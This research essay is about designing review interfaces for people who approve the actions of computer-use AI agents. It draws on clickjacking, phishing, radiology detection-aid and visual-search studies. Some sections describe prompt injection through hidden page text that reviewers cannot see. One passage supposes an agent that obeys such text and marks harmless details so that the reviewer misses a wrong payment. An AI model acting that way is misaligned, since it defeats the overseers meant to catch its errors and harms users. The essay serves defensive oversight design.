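- People playing a fast clicking game could end up clicking on a Facebook Like button.

The table shows the main results. For the game, it includes only people who clicked the first time their pointer reached the Like button, because those who hesitated had probably noticed the button.

| Unwanted click | Defence | People who made it |
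| --- | --- | --- |
| Webcam | None | 31 of 72 (43%) |
| Webcam | Rest of the page freezes when the pointer comes near the button | 3 of 72 (4%) |
| Webcam | Freezing and dimming | 2 of 71 (3%) |
| Google account | None | 43 of 90 (48%) |
| Google account | Button ignores clicks for its first quarter of a second | 2 of 91 (2%) |
| Google account | Button ignores clicks for its first half second | 1 of 89 (1%) |
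| Like button | None | 78 of 84 (93%) |
| Like button | Combined defences, including freezing and a half-second delay | 12 of 73 (16%) |
| Like button | Combined defences and dimming | 10 of 73 (14%) |
| Like button | Combined defences and another half-second delay once the pointer arrives | 3 of 73 (4%) |

In the double-click test, a delay of a quarter of a second was enough to prevent nearly all the unwanted clicks. In the game, the extra delay after the pointer arrived cut unwanted clicks from 16 to 4 per cent.

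Dimming everything around the button added no measurable protection. In the webcam test, freezing alone had already brought the rate down to that of people who met no deception (4 of 68), so dimming had little left to improve. The game left more room for improvement, but the small drop there could easily be chance. No group had dimming without the other defences, so the experiment doesn't show what dimming would do alone.

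These defences can stop only clicks that people don't mean to make. Even with both delays, 45 of 73 players clicked on the Like button, including those who hesitated first. Another group played a version that showed the webcam button as the next target, with no attempt to misdirect the click, and 69 of 71 clicked on it. After many quick clicks, and with a $100 prize on offer, people treated a permission button like any other target. A reviewer working through a long series of approval requests could do the same.

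Websites can use a setting that stops browsers from displaying them inside other sites' pages, which prevents many forms of clickjacking. Like buttons can't use this setting, because they have to appear on other sites. Some sites that could use it don't. When Alsharnouby and colleagues built their fake sites, Gmail used it but most of the large Canadian banks did not. The setting also doesn't protect a request that opens in its own window, as the Google account request did. Some browsers therefore make their own permission prompts ignore clicks for a moment after they appear.

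Approval requests in a review interface should have the same short delay. Otherwise, a reviewer who is clicking on something else when a request pops up could approve it by accident.

Agents need a safeguard against pages that change between the screenshot and the click, perhaps only because a slow advertisement has loaded and pushed the buttons down. A reviewer who approved the click from the same screenshot wouldn't have seen the change either. Software could take a new screenshot immediately before the click and cancel the click if the target looked different. Huang and colleagues built a comparable check for people into a browser. It compared what was on screen at a sensitive button with what the button should look like, and cancelled the click if the two didn't match. The check took at most about 30 milliseconds on the five examples they measured.

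### Text that the agent reads and the reviewer doesn't

A web page can contain instructions that an agent reads and a person does not notice. Directing the reviewer to the right part of the screen can't help if the text isn't visible there. A saliency model can't find the text either, because its input is the same image the reviewer sees.

Agents and people also read ordinary pages differently. As Tang and Chen explain, some agents read the page's code, roughly in the order it was written, so an element's size and colour matter less to them than to a person. Others work from screenshots but may focus on a bright button and miss a discreet opt-out link that a person would have understood. So even a reviewer who has looked carefully at the whole page doesn't know what the agent took from it.

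The review interface could show the reviewer the text the agent read, but the full text of a page may run to thousands of words, and a reviewer would skip much of it. A more practical tool would compare the agent's text with the text visible on screen and show only the differences. This would still produce false alarms, because many pages contain harmless text that most visitors never see, such as descriptions of pictures for blind users. For agents that work from screenshots, a text-recognition program could list, at a readable size, all the words it found in the image.

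Automated checks can also examine what the agent is about to do, regardless of what it has read. If the user asked for two museum tickets, a simple rule could block payments to anyone but the museum. Microsoft advises customers to run computer-use agents in isolated environments and to apply validation checks before the agents carry out instructions. Fixed rules catch only the problems that someone anticipated. A language model could check for a wider range of problems, but if it reads the same page, the same hidden instructions might mislead it.

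### Whether deceivers need saliency models

A deceiver can often rely on familiar layout habits to find the parts of a page that visitors are likely to skip, because people tend to overlook things that are small, low on the page or similar to advertisements. A saliency model could also help, but in Yuan and Li's search experiment, a trained network predicted search times only slightly better than a simple formula based on things like position and size.

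Phishers have even less to design, because copying a real page gives them a layout that already works. Darwish and Bataineh (2012), in *Eye tracking analysis of browser security indicators*, found that clean, simple designs make it easier for people to find the login area but also lead them to overlook the security indicators. *Through the Frosted Glass* (2014) describes a survey in which colouring part of the browser green may have prompted people to read an address they would otherwise have ignored. According to the paper, this implies that phishers do better not to draw attention at all.

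A company with customers also has better data than a saliency model provides, since it can count how many people leave a box ticked. Keeping saliency models from designers of deceptive pages would therefore protect few people. Designers of review interfaces have more to gain from these models, because reviewers who miss something rarely know to report it.

### Results from people who were watching for trouble

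Some of the highest deception rates were measured in people who had no reason to be suspicious. The workers in Huang and colleagues' study expected a one-minute task, and Tang and Chen didn't tell participants that their study was about deception. Reviewers are supposed to be on their guard, so these rates may overstate how often they would be fooled.

Being on guard does not reliably protect people from deception. Alsharnouby and colleagues' participants were looking for fake websites and still accepted 47 per cent of them. Lain and colleagues had told their participants to report suspicious emails, yet about three quarters of the phishing attempts succeeded when links opened as usual. Xiong and colleagues told participants exactly where to look, but the participants still rated 32 per cent of the fake pages as safe in the online study and 16 per cent in the laboratory.

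Reviewers at work could do worse than these participants, because people miss more when targets are rare. More than half of the websites in Alsharnouby and colleagues' study were fake, whereas a reviewer may see hundreds of honest pages for every deceptive one. But reviewers can check a page against the user's request and look for evidence outside the page. Three participants in that study searched for the websites on Google and compared the results with what they had been shown, and these three made the most correct judgements.

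Whether a deceptive element counts as unnoticeable depends on who was looking. A test relevant to reviewers would tell participants that some pages contain a problem and give them as much time as a reviewer has. Most of the pages would be harmless, and participants would have to point to the problem so that a lucky guess doesn't count as noticing it.

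## Marking regions for the reviewer

Software could find and outline problems that reviewers might overlook, such as a ticked donation box or a misspelled address. Radiologists have used similar software, called computer-aided detection, for years. Their experience suggests that marks help people find the marked problems but can make them worse at finding unmarked ones.

### How the marks work

A detection program for mammograms scores each suspicious region and marks those that score above a threshold. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes a current display in which circles mark soft tissue, diamonds mark calcium deposits and coloured numbers give the scores. The radiologist still decides whether to call the woman back for tests. With a lower threshold, the program marks more cancers but also more harmless spots.

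Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an estimate that older programs cost over $400 million a year and research showing that they did little to improve cancer detection. Part of the problem, according to Kunar, is that developers typically tested them on sets with many cancers, although cancers are rare in real screening.

### The Swedish trial

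The best evidence for newer programs is a Swedish randomised trial of almost 106,000 women, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is standard practice in Europe. For the other half, an AI program analysed the mammogram first. It sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it highlighted suspicious findings, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

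Screening found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5 per cent) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8 per cent) without it. The remaining cancers were found after a negative screening result, mostly within two years. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and in an interim analysis the AI had reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards (82 against 93, a difference that could be due to chance). So most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light during follow-up. Finding cancers early is the purpose of screening, but the higher percentage doesn't mean that far fewer women went home with a cancer that soon became apparent.

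The improvement can't all be attributed to the marks, because the program also decided how many people read each mammogram. If radiologists knew which mammograms were high risk, that alone may have made them expect more cancers and miss fewer. The trial had no group with marks but without sorting. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, describes a smaller test in which radiologists had AI support but no sorting. They found 86 per cent of cancers, up from 83 per cent, and did not take longer.

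Sorting could also help with agent review. Software could send risky orders to two reviewers and routine orders to one, whether or not it marked anything on the page.

### Where radiologists look when they have marks

For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They read them with and without an AI program that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

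| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy mammograms cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast covered by gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time until the first look at the cancer | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

Each of the first two differences could be due to chance, but a combined measure of accuracy clearly improved. The AI made the radiologists look at the cancer for longer and at the rest of the breast less, but it did not bring their eyes to the cancer any sooner. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it probably was for cancers that the AI had marked. But the same change could mean that a radiologist never looks at an unmarked cancer.

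Marks don't always reduce coverage. In a pilot study, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that were right about 80 per cent of the time. When a box correctly surrounded a nodule or mass, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without the box, but they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Some of the extra time and coverage may not be due to the boxes, because the session with boxes always came first and the radiologists had already seen every X-ray when they read them without boxes.

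Twelve of the X-rays had a nodule or mass but no box. One radiologist, who agreed with the boxes on 95 per cent of all the X-rays, gave the right answer on two of these 12 with the boxes switched on and on eight with them off. The other two radiologists did slightly better with the boxes on. An average over all three would hide the danger of the boxes for the first radiologist.

### Targets that the software doesn't mark

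In 2012, Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe asked people without medical training to search for a letter in a noisy image while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Some people saw marks on most of the targets. They missed more of the unmarked targets than people who saw no marks, and they looked at less of the image.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested the same idea with real mammograms. They taught 24 people to recognise one cancer and showed them 5,000 images, of which 100 contained it. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of the 100, was in the wrong place in 20, and was absent in the other 20. Participants knew that the box could be misplaced or missing.

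| Rare cancers | Share missed |
| --- | --- |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% |
| No box | 25.8% |
| Separate group that never had boxes | 10.2% |

When a cancer had no box, people who were used to boxes missed it more than twice as often as people who had never had them. Over all 100 cancers, the rates in the table work out at 11.5 per cent missed with the boxes and 10.2 per cent without them. That difference could easily be chance, but the boxes produced no visible benefit overall, even though they were right on most of the cancers.

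People missed fewer cancers with a box in the wrong place than with no box, possibly because they only had to say whether there was a cancer, not point to it. Some may have answered yes because of whatever was in the box, and that would have counted as a success.

The case against marks is weaker in a harder version of the experiment, in which participants looked for several kinds of lump, some cancerous and some benign. Those who saw boxes on some images missed 16.3 per cent of the rare cancers that had no box, while a separate group that never saw boxes missed 20.0 per cent. But the group with boxes also raised many more false alarms, on 32 per cent of healthy images without a box and 47 per cent of those with one, compared with 13 per cent in the other group. The boxes seem to have made people more willing to report something, and this hid some of the boxes' harm.

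These participants were mostly students, but *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals also depend on the marks. Ten readers from the British screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark. The median reader found 71 per cent of these cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it, although practice should have raised the result in the second session. Readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on the mammograms with these cancers when they had the AI.

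Wrong marks did not have the same effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers gave the right answer more often with the marks (39 per cent) than without them (21 per cent). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. The AI had put three marks on it, yet only two of the ten readers wrongly reported something with AI, compared with six without it. The marks had scores of 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers. The AI failed on nearly half the mammograms in the set, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary work.

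Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions, also affects judgements about things people have already noticed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied radiologists who received an AI's suggestion for classifying each mammogram on the standard breast-imaging scale. The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Decision Support Systems for Mammography* reports that wrong suggestions could impair radiologists at every level of expertise. The experiment had no comparison condition without AI, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

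In an experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign lump when a mark appeared elsewhere on the image. Getting reviewers to look at the whole page would therefore not remove all the harm from a missing or misplaced mark.

### When marking lowers total detection

Whether marks help overall depends on how many of the problems they cover. Suppose reviewers find 70 per cent of an agent's errors without marks. With marks, they find 90 per cent of the errors inside a mark but only 45 per cent of those outside. If the software marks a share p of the errors, the share that reviewers find is:

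p × 0.90 + (1 − p) × 0.45

The table applies this to 100 errors. All the rates are invented.

| Errors that the software marks | Found inside marks | Found outside marks | Total found | Change from 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 72 | 9 | 81 | +11 |
| 60 | 54 | 18 | 72 | +2 |
| 40 | 36 | 27 | 63 | −7 |

The break-even point is the value of p at which marking makes no difference. If reviewers find a share i of the errors inside marks, a share o of those outside and a share u when there are no marks at all, it is:

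p = (u − o) / (i − o)

In the example, this is 0.25 / 0.45, or about 56 per cent. Software that marks less than 56 per cent of errors does more harm than good, even though reviewers find nine in ten of the errors it marks.

The same formula explains the result of Kunar and colleagues' first experiment with boxes. People found 94.4 per cent of the cancers inside a box, an average of 79.7 per cent of the others, and 89.8 per cent when there were no boxes. To break even, the boxes would have had to surround about 69 per cent of the cancers, but they surrounded only 60 per cent.

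The calculation treats the rate at which reviewers catch errors outside the marks as fixed, which it probably isn't. The more often the marks are right, the more people are likely to rely on them, so better software could make reviewers worse at finding the errors it doesn't mark. The formula also counts every error as equally serious. If the software marks wrong dates but not payments to the wrong company, reviewers can catch more errors in total while the losses grow.

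Deception makes this worse, because a dishonest ticket seller can change a page until the software no longer marks it. Software that marks 80 per cent of the problems in a test might mark only 40 per cent of those on deceptive pages. In the example, reviewers with marks would then find 7 fewer errors than reviewers without them, instead of 11 more. They would have no way to notice, because the marks they saw would be as accurate as before.

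### Warnings that make people stop

People can also click past marks on a computer screen out of habit. In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested ways to draw people's attention to the most important part of a security message. In two of their experiments, people saw a request to install software before an online task, with clues that the software might be harmful. Some versions only made the important field more visible. Others also blocked the risky button for a while, for example until the person had done something with the field. People who saw the blocking versions were less likely to ignore the clues.

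In a third experiment, participants first saw the same message many times, with nothing useful in the highlighted field. Then the field contained information they needed. Participants who saw the blocking versions were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw the ordinary message. This suggests that messages requiring an action can stay more effective after habituation than ordinary ones. Lain and colleagues similarly found that people fell for fewer phishing links when they had to identify the domain first.

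Another approach is to vary how a warning looks. Anthony Vance and colleagues reported in 2018 that people's attention to repeated security warnings declined over a working week, but much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. In a three-week field experiment with phone apps, people also kept heeding changing warnings more than fixed ones.

A review interface could use both ideas, within limits. A blocked button slows the reviewer at every request, so the interface should block it only for payments and other actions that are hard to undo. Warnings that vary in appearance are harder to learn and easier for a web page to imitate. The software could vary the layout or colour but always show the warning outside the browser panel, where the page can't draw anything.

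Neither idea helps with a problem the software hasn't detected. A blocked button next to the wrong field might even do harm by drawing the reviewer's attention away from the real problem.

### What to mark

A review interface could mark only what its software finds suspicious, as detection programs do in radiology. An unmarked area then looks safe, which is probably what misled the British readers. Alternatively, the interface could mark the same important fields on every order: the date, the number of tickets, the total, the payment recipient and any preselected option. These marks would show the reviewer what to check without implying that the marked fields are wrong or that the rest are safe.

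Reviewers will get used to fixed marks, and may then give even less attention than before to a notice about an annual membership that isn't on the list. This is a reason to keep the separate question about things the user didn't ask for.

To help a reviewer who has forgotten which date the user asked for, the interface could show it next to the date on the page, as in "Requested: 21 March. On this page: 14 March". The software would have to read both dates correctly, but comparing two dates is much easier than deciding whether a whole page is suspicious.

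Reviewers also take longer on images with more marks. In the study of British readers, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. Some of that difference may arise because harder images get more marks. But someone who reviews hundreds of orders a week would notice nine extra seconds on each, and might start to skip the marks.

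The wording around the marks can also affect detection. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that people detect more cancers when the instructions stress that the marks can be wrong. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports similar suggestions from Dratsch, such as showing how probable each of the AI's outputs is and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. A review interface could show which fields the software has checked and which it hasn't, so that a reviewer doesn't assume an unmarked refund condition is safe.

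### Who does the marking

The agent under review is the easiest source of marks, because it has already read the page and has the task, but it is the worst source for many of the errors that matter. If an agent misreads the calendar and picks the wrong Saturday, it will treat the date on the order page as correct and leave it unmarked. If it had recognised the error, it would probably have corrected it. The marks would therefore tend to be missing where the agent is wrong, and the share p in the formula would be low even if the agent marked many regions.

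In the invented example, if an agent marked only 10 of its own 100 errors, reviewers would find about 50 errors (9 marked and 40.5 unmarked) instead of 70.

The agent's marks can still be useful when they show where it was unsure. In the aquarium task, a mark on the estimated youth price would have drawn attention to something reviewers often missed. Reviewers can reasonably treat such a mark as a reason to look closer, but they shouldn't assume that an unmarked field has been checked.

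Even that limited trust is misplaced if the agent has followed hidden instructions on a page. It could then mark several harmless details and leave the payment unmarked, which would draw the reviewer's eyes away from the problem. The reviewer could not detect this from the marks alone.

Separate software is safer if its errors differ from the agent's. A different company's model might share fewer of the agent's weaknesses than a second copy of the agent's model would, but it may have been trained on much the same data. Simple rules, such as comparing the total with the user's budget, differ more from the agent but cover few kinds of error. A sensible arrangement would use rules for the fixed fields and a separate model for the rest, and show the reviewer whether a rule or the model made each mark.

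### When to reveal the marks

Marks that appear with the page influence the reviewer's search from the start. According to Kunar, radiologists in the United States must read the unmarked image before they see the marks. Kunar tested this order with 20 people without medical training, who looked for cancers present in 10 per cent of the mammograms.

People missed 29 per cent of the cancers when they saw the marks from the start, and 21 per cent when they had to answer before seeing the marks, with no significant rise in false alarms. But the advantage came from the cases where the mark was in the wrong place. Where the mark was right, people missed more cancers if it came late (11 per cent) than if it was there from the start (6 per cent). Kunar thinks some of them stuck to their first answer. They also spent about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first.

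If the marks are nearly always right, reviewers may find more problems by seeing them from the start. If the marks are often wrong, or if someone may be trying to evade them, it is safer for reviewers to look first without them.

People can search less carefully at first if they know that marks will appear later. Kunar cites an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected marks looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than people who expected none. Kunar's own participants still found more cancers with late marks, so this carelessness did not cancel the benefit.

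Letting users choose whether to see the marks worked badly. In another of Kunar's experiments, people could ask for the marks after giving their first answer, and did so on only 34 per cent of the images. They missed 32 per cent of the cancers, compared with 26 per cent when the marks appeared automatically, though they also raised fewer false alarms (17 per cent compared with 30 per cent).

Before an agent makes a purchase, the reviewer could first approve or reject the order without seeing any marks. If the reviewer approved it and the software had found a problem, the interface would then show the mark and ask for a second decision before the agent paid. Orders where the reviewer's decision matched the software's result would need no second look. A reviewer watching an agent live has no time for two looks, so the marks should appear immediately, and the software should pause the agent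 if the problem is serious.

Some breast screening studies keep the AI's result from the radiologists altogether. In the study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if the AI's risk score was high enough, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had reported anything. The AI could therefore add detections without changing how the radiologists searched. The same arrangement would suit agent review at a company with several reviewers, where a second person could look at the orders on which the first reviewer and the software disagreed.

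Before adopting any of these designs, a company should count the planted problems its reviewers find inside and outside the marks, and compare both counts with those from reviewers who have no marks. It should also compare results for each reviewer, since one who accepts nearly every mark may need a different design from colleagues who keep searching.

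## Getting reviewers to cover the whole screen

Marks help with the problems that software can detect, but reviewers have to search the page themselves to find the others. Engineers who studied factory inspection estimated how long such a search takes, and psychologists have tested whether people search better when an eye tracker shows them what they have skipped.

### The time a search takes

Colin Drury, an industrial engineer, and colleagues modelled how inspectors look for faults in products such as circuit boards. *Survey of Visual Search Performance Models to Evaluate Accuracy and Speed* (Kee, 2017) reviews their models and several others. In each fixation, an inspector takes in a small area called the visual lobe, which is much the same as the useful field of view in radiology.

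The models describe two extreme ways to search. In a systematic search, the inspector never looks at the same area twice, so the search ends after a fixed time. In a random search, the next fixation is as likely to land on an area the inspector has already checked as on any other. The probability of having found the target by time t is then:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−t / T)

T is the average time a random search takes to find the target. If the inspector notices the target whenever it falls within the lobe, T is also the time that one complete systematic search takes:

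T = t₀ × A / a

Here A is the area of the display, a is the area of the lobe and t₀ is the length of a fixation.

From 60 centimetres away, a desktop monitor covers about 1,400 square degrees of a reviewer's view, and each square degree is about 1 centimetre wide on the screen. Suppose the reviewer inspects 20 square degrees per fixation, a circle about 5 centimetres across, and each fixation lasts 0.3 seconds. A systematic search of the screen then takes 70 fixations, or 21 seconds.

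| Time spent searching | Chance of finding the problem, systematic search | Chance of finding the problem, random search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 24% | 21% |
| 10.5 seconds | 50% | 39% |
| 21 seconds | 100% | 63% |
| 42 seconds | 100% | 86% |
| 63 seconds | 100% | 95% |

Scanning the page systematically hardly helps if the agent leaves after five seconds, because the reviewer has had no time to look at anything twice. The advantage grows as the reviewer has already seen more of the page.

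Real searches fall between these two models. Both predict search times well, but neither fully matches how people's eyes move. *A variable-memory model of visual search* therefore describes people who intend to search systematically but forget some of the places they have checked. This fits the finding that people remember poorly where they have looked. A reviewer would need 20 to 63 seconds for a 95 per cent chance of finding the problem, depending on how much they forget.

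Someone searching at random finds 63 of 100 problems in the first 21 seconds, 23 in the next 21 and only 9 in the 21 after that. At some point, further searching costs more than it is likely to save. Drury and Chi calculated this point for circuit boards, and two experiments with ten participants supported their model. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should search longer before a bank transfer than before a €20 ticket order.

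The 21 seconds depend on several idealisations:

- The lobe has a fixed size. For small print it might be only 5 square degrees, and the systematic search would then take 84 seconds.
- The areas fit together perfectly. Circles have to overlap to leave no gaps, which adds about a fifth to the time.
- The reviewer notices every problem within the lobe. If they notice only half, the average random search takes 42 seconds, and one systematic search finds only half the problems.
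- The problem could be anywhere with equal probability. Someone who knows where checkout pages show the date will find it sooner.
- The page stays still and fits on one screen.

The model also covers only the search for a target, but an inspector who finds one still has to decide whether it is a fault. Drury therefore combined search with a second stage for this decision. If a reviewer has a 63 per cent chance of finding a problem and an 80 per cent chance of then judging it correctly, the chance of catching it is about 50 per cent.

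*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that the two-stage model predicted both detections and false alarms well in 11 datasets, with correlations above 0.8 in all but one. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger tested the model on airport security inspection, where the possible threats keep changing.

### How often inspectors are wrong

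Very simple inspections can have error rates as low as one in a thousand, but See and colleagues put the typical rate at 20 to 30 per cent. In *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater*, Leach and Morris (1998) found a much higher rate, 47 per cent, for inspecting welds by eye, and 24 per cent for inspecting them with magnetic particles.

A low miss rate can also come with a high rate of false alarms. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes an experiment in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry examined 140 parts. They rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, but also 35 per cent of the good ones. A reviewer who stopped correct ticket orders that often would drive users away.

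Hiring people with a talent for inspection is difficult. Ann Speed, one of See's co-authors, tested more than 1,000 American airport screeners and tried to predict their accuracy from measures of intelligence, eyesight and visual search. In any reasonably large sample, no combination of these measures explained more than 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

See and colleagues consider search the stage of inspection most likely to go wrong, whereas on chest X-rays only about 30 per cent of misses are search errors. Factory inspectors often look for a small but unmistakable scratch on a large surface, while radiologists look for faint shapes that resemble normal anatomy. A wrong date on screen is more like the scratch, which is a reason to expect better coverage to help reviewers more than it helps radiologists.

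### Feedback about long looks

In 1990, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski used an eye tracker to pick out the parts of a chest X-ray that a radiologist should check again. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) describes the method. A radiologist first searched the X-ray for tumours. The computer then circled every place where the radiologist's gaze had rested for more than a second, and the radiologist looked again.

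The idea came from how long radiologists looked at different areas. Their eyes rested on missed tumours for an average of 2.44 seconds, nearly as long as on the tumours they reported (2.76 seconds) and much longer than on healthy tissue (0.51 seconds). A long look was therefore a sign that something might be there, even if the radiologist had dismissed it.

The circles improved a combined measure of detection performance by 16 per cent. Compared with a second look without circles, correct reports rose by 20 per cent and false alarms fell by 27 per cent. Most other ways of directing radiologists' attention had increased both correct reports and false alarms.

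The eye tracker may not have been necessary. In a follow-up, the same researchers circled places likely to contain tumours without using any gaze data, and performance improved by 21 per cent. In the 1993 experiments, trainee radiologists saw each X-ray for a fifth of a second after two lines had shown them where to look. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.61 without a circle on the X-ray and 0.77 with one. The circle itself seems to help by separating the suspicious spot from the distracting anatomy around it, but people were also less likely to detect tumours outside it.

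### Feedback about places not looked at

In *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, Drew and Williams (2017) ran six experiments with 109 people to test whether it helps to show people what they have missed altogether. Participants looked for a small, faint shape hidden in an image, usually an outdoor photograph.

In the first three experiments, participants could hold down a key to see a red tint over either the areas they had looked at or the areas they hadn't. Neither version made them more accurate or faster. In the fourth experiment, a grey veil covered the whole image and faded wherever they looked. Participants took much longer, but the share of targets they found hardly changed (56 and 58 per cent).

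In the last two experiments, participants gave an answer, and the computer then showed them only the ten areas, out of 24, that they had looked at the least. They could then change their answer. In the fifth experiment, they found 80 per cent of the targets with this feedback and 71 per cent without it. But the sixth experiment, in which targets were more common, showed no benefit. Drew and Williams think the improvement in the fifth was a fluke, because the ten areas included the target on only about 8 per cent of the trials that had one.

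*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) tested similar feedback on students. Some searched crowded drawings for Waldo, a cartoon character in a striped shirt, and others searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 per cent of the pictures contained a target.

| Feedback | Targets found without it | Targets found with it | Time before correctly answering "not there", without and with it |
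| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waldo: a grey veil lifted wherever people looked | 65.3% | 75.5% | 30.8 and 37.8 seconds |
| Waldo: a grey veil covered each area after people looked there | 65.9% | 53.4% | 29.8 and 19.4 seconds |
| Waldo: the veil lifted area by area in reading order, without an eye tracker | 71.0% | 59.1% | 28.1 and 28.0 seconds |
| Letters: a veil covered each area after people looked there | 34.7% | 32.2% | 5.5 and 6.4 seconds |
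| Letters: a veil lifted wherever people looked | 34.7% | 36.9% | 5.5 and 6.9 seconds |

Only the first version helped, and it didn't help with letters. Covering the areas people had already visited hurt their search in the Waldo drawings, probably because each area contained many figures. People rarely went back to an area once it was covered, with return visits falling from 30 to 13 per cent. If Waldo was not among the first figures they checked, they missed him.

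Software that greyed out the parts of a checkout page a reviewer had seen could cause the same problem. The order summary might go grey after the reviewer had read the total but not the date.

### Why one kind of feedback worked

The 1990 circles and the later veils addressed different kinds of misses. Kundel and colleagues used circles to send radiologists back to places they had looked at for a long time, where they might have made a decision error. Drew and Williams used veils to send people back to places they had barely looked at. This could correct only search errors, and judging by their data, there were few of those to correct. Drew and Williams suggest the feedback might work better in a search task where people often fail to look at the target.

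The amount and timing of the information differed too. The radiologists saw a few circles after they had searched, which gave them specific places to reconsider. The other participants saw a tint over a grid while they were still searching, so they had a second display to monitor. The radiologists could also use their training when they looked again, while someone who doesn't recognise a faint shape the first time may do no better the second time.

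Feedback doesn't seem to improve people's memory of their search much either. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which a moving window highlighted where people were looking as they searched, but their memory of where they had looked was only marginally better.

The circles seem the better model for agent review, but long looks are harder to interpret on a page full of text. A reviewer may spend ten seconds on the refund conditions just because they are long. Software could compare the reviewer's time on each passage with the normal reading time and circle only the passages that took unusually long. It would still miss a wrong date that the reviewer had read and accepted in a third of a second.

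### Prompts about neglected displays

Software can wait until something important happens and check whether the person looks, instead of showing the whole history of their gaze. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested this in *Eyes on the Mission* with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for missiles along a convoy's route. The information appeared on three 70-inch displays and a touchscreen table.

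An eye tracker recorded where students looked on the main map display. When a drone was destroyed, for example, the software displayed a message if the student didn't look at the relevant area within three seconds. For other events, it changed a colour or flashed a red box. The software did nothing if the student was already looking there.

Students who did their first run without the prompts scored better with them, while those who started with the prompts scored about the same in both runs. One would expect this if the prompts and practice each helped by a similar amount, because the first group had both benefits in its second run, while the second group gained practice but lost the prompts. The order effect is therefore not a strong reason to doubt that the prompts help.

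A more serious problem is that students in the run without prompts never got the extra messages, so the messages may have helped regardless of where students were looking. To show that the eye tracker was useful, the experiment would have needed another group that saw every message every time. In addition, 88 per cent of the students said they hadn't noticed the prompts, although some described in interviews how the messages had helped them. The prompts also did not reliably change how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption.

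In *Attention Guidance Agents with Eye-tracking*, Durant, Wilkins and colleagues built a similar system for a simulated cockpit. The user has to watch warning lights, keep a drifting target centred and manage the fuel pumps. When one of these tasks needs attention, the software can highlight it or draw an arrow where the user is looking. The arrow is a sensible response to tunnelling because it appears where the user's attention already is. However, Durant and colleagues tested the system only on simulated users, so it isn't known whether it would help real users perform better.

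They also warn that several alerts at once can leave people unsure which to deal with first, and that people start to ignore alerts that come too often. Reviewers of agents would be especially likely to ignore alerts about what they skipped, because most of it is harmless. Wu and Wolfe similarly advise against a system that requires full coverage of a medical image.

For ticket orders, software could prompt the reviewer only when an important field changes and the reviewer doesn't look at it. For example, if the total rose from €24 to €29, an arrow could appear beside the cursor. But software that can detect the change could also show it to every reviewer, which wouldn't require an eye tracker.

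### Measures without an eye tracker

Few reviewers have an eye tracker, so simpler measures may matter more. The table lists six, with the approximate cost of each and the misses it could prevent.

| Measure | Extra time for reviewers | Misses it could prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set viewing order | About 21 seconds per screenful for a complete search | Search errors |
| Checklist | About two minutes per trace in one comparison | Search errors and forgotten requirements |
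| Pause before a consequential action | As long as the reviewer takes to look | Search errors on pages that would otherwise disappear |
| Showing only what changed | Little or none, and possibly a saving | Search errors and unnoticed changes |
| Question about a field's content | 7 to 10 seconds per question | Search and recognition errors, and some decision errors |
| Second independent reviewer | As much as the first review | All three kinds, if the reviewers make different mistakes |

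#### A set viewing order

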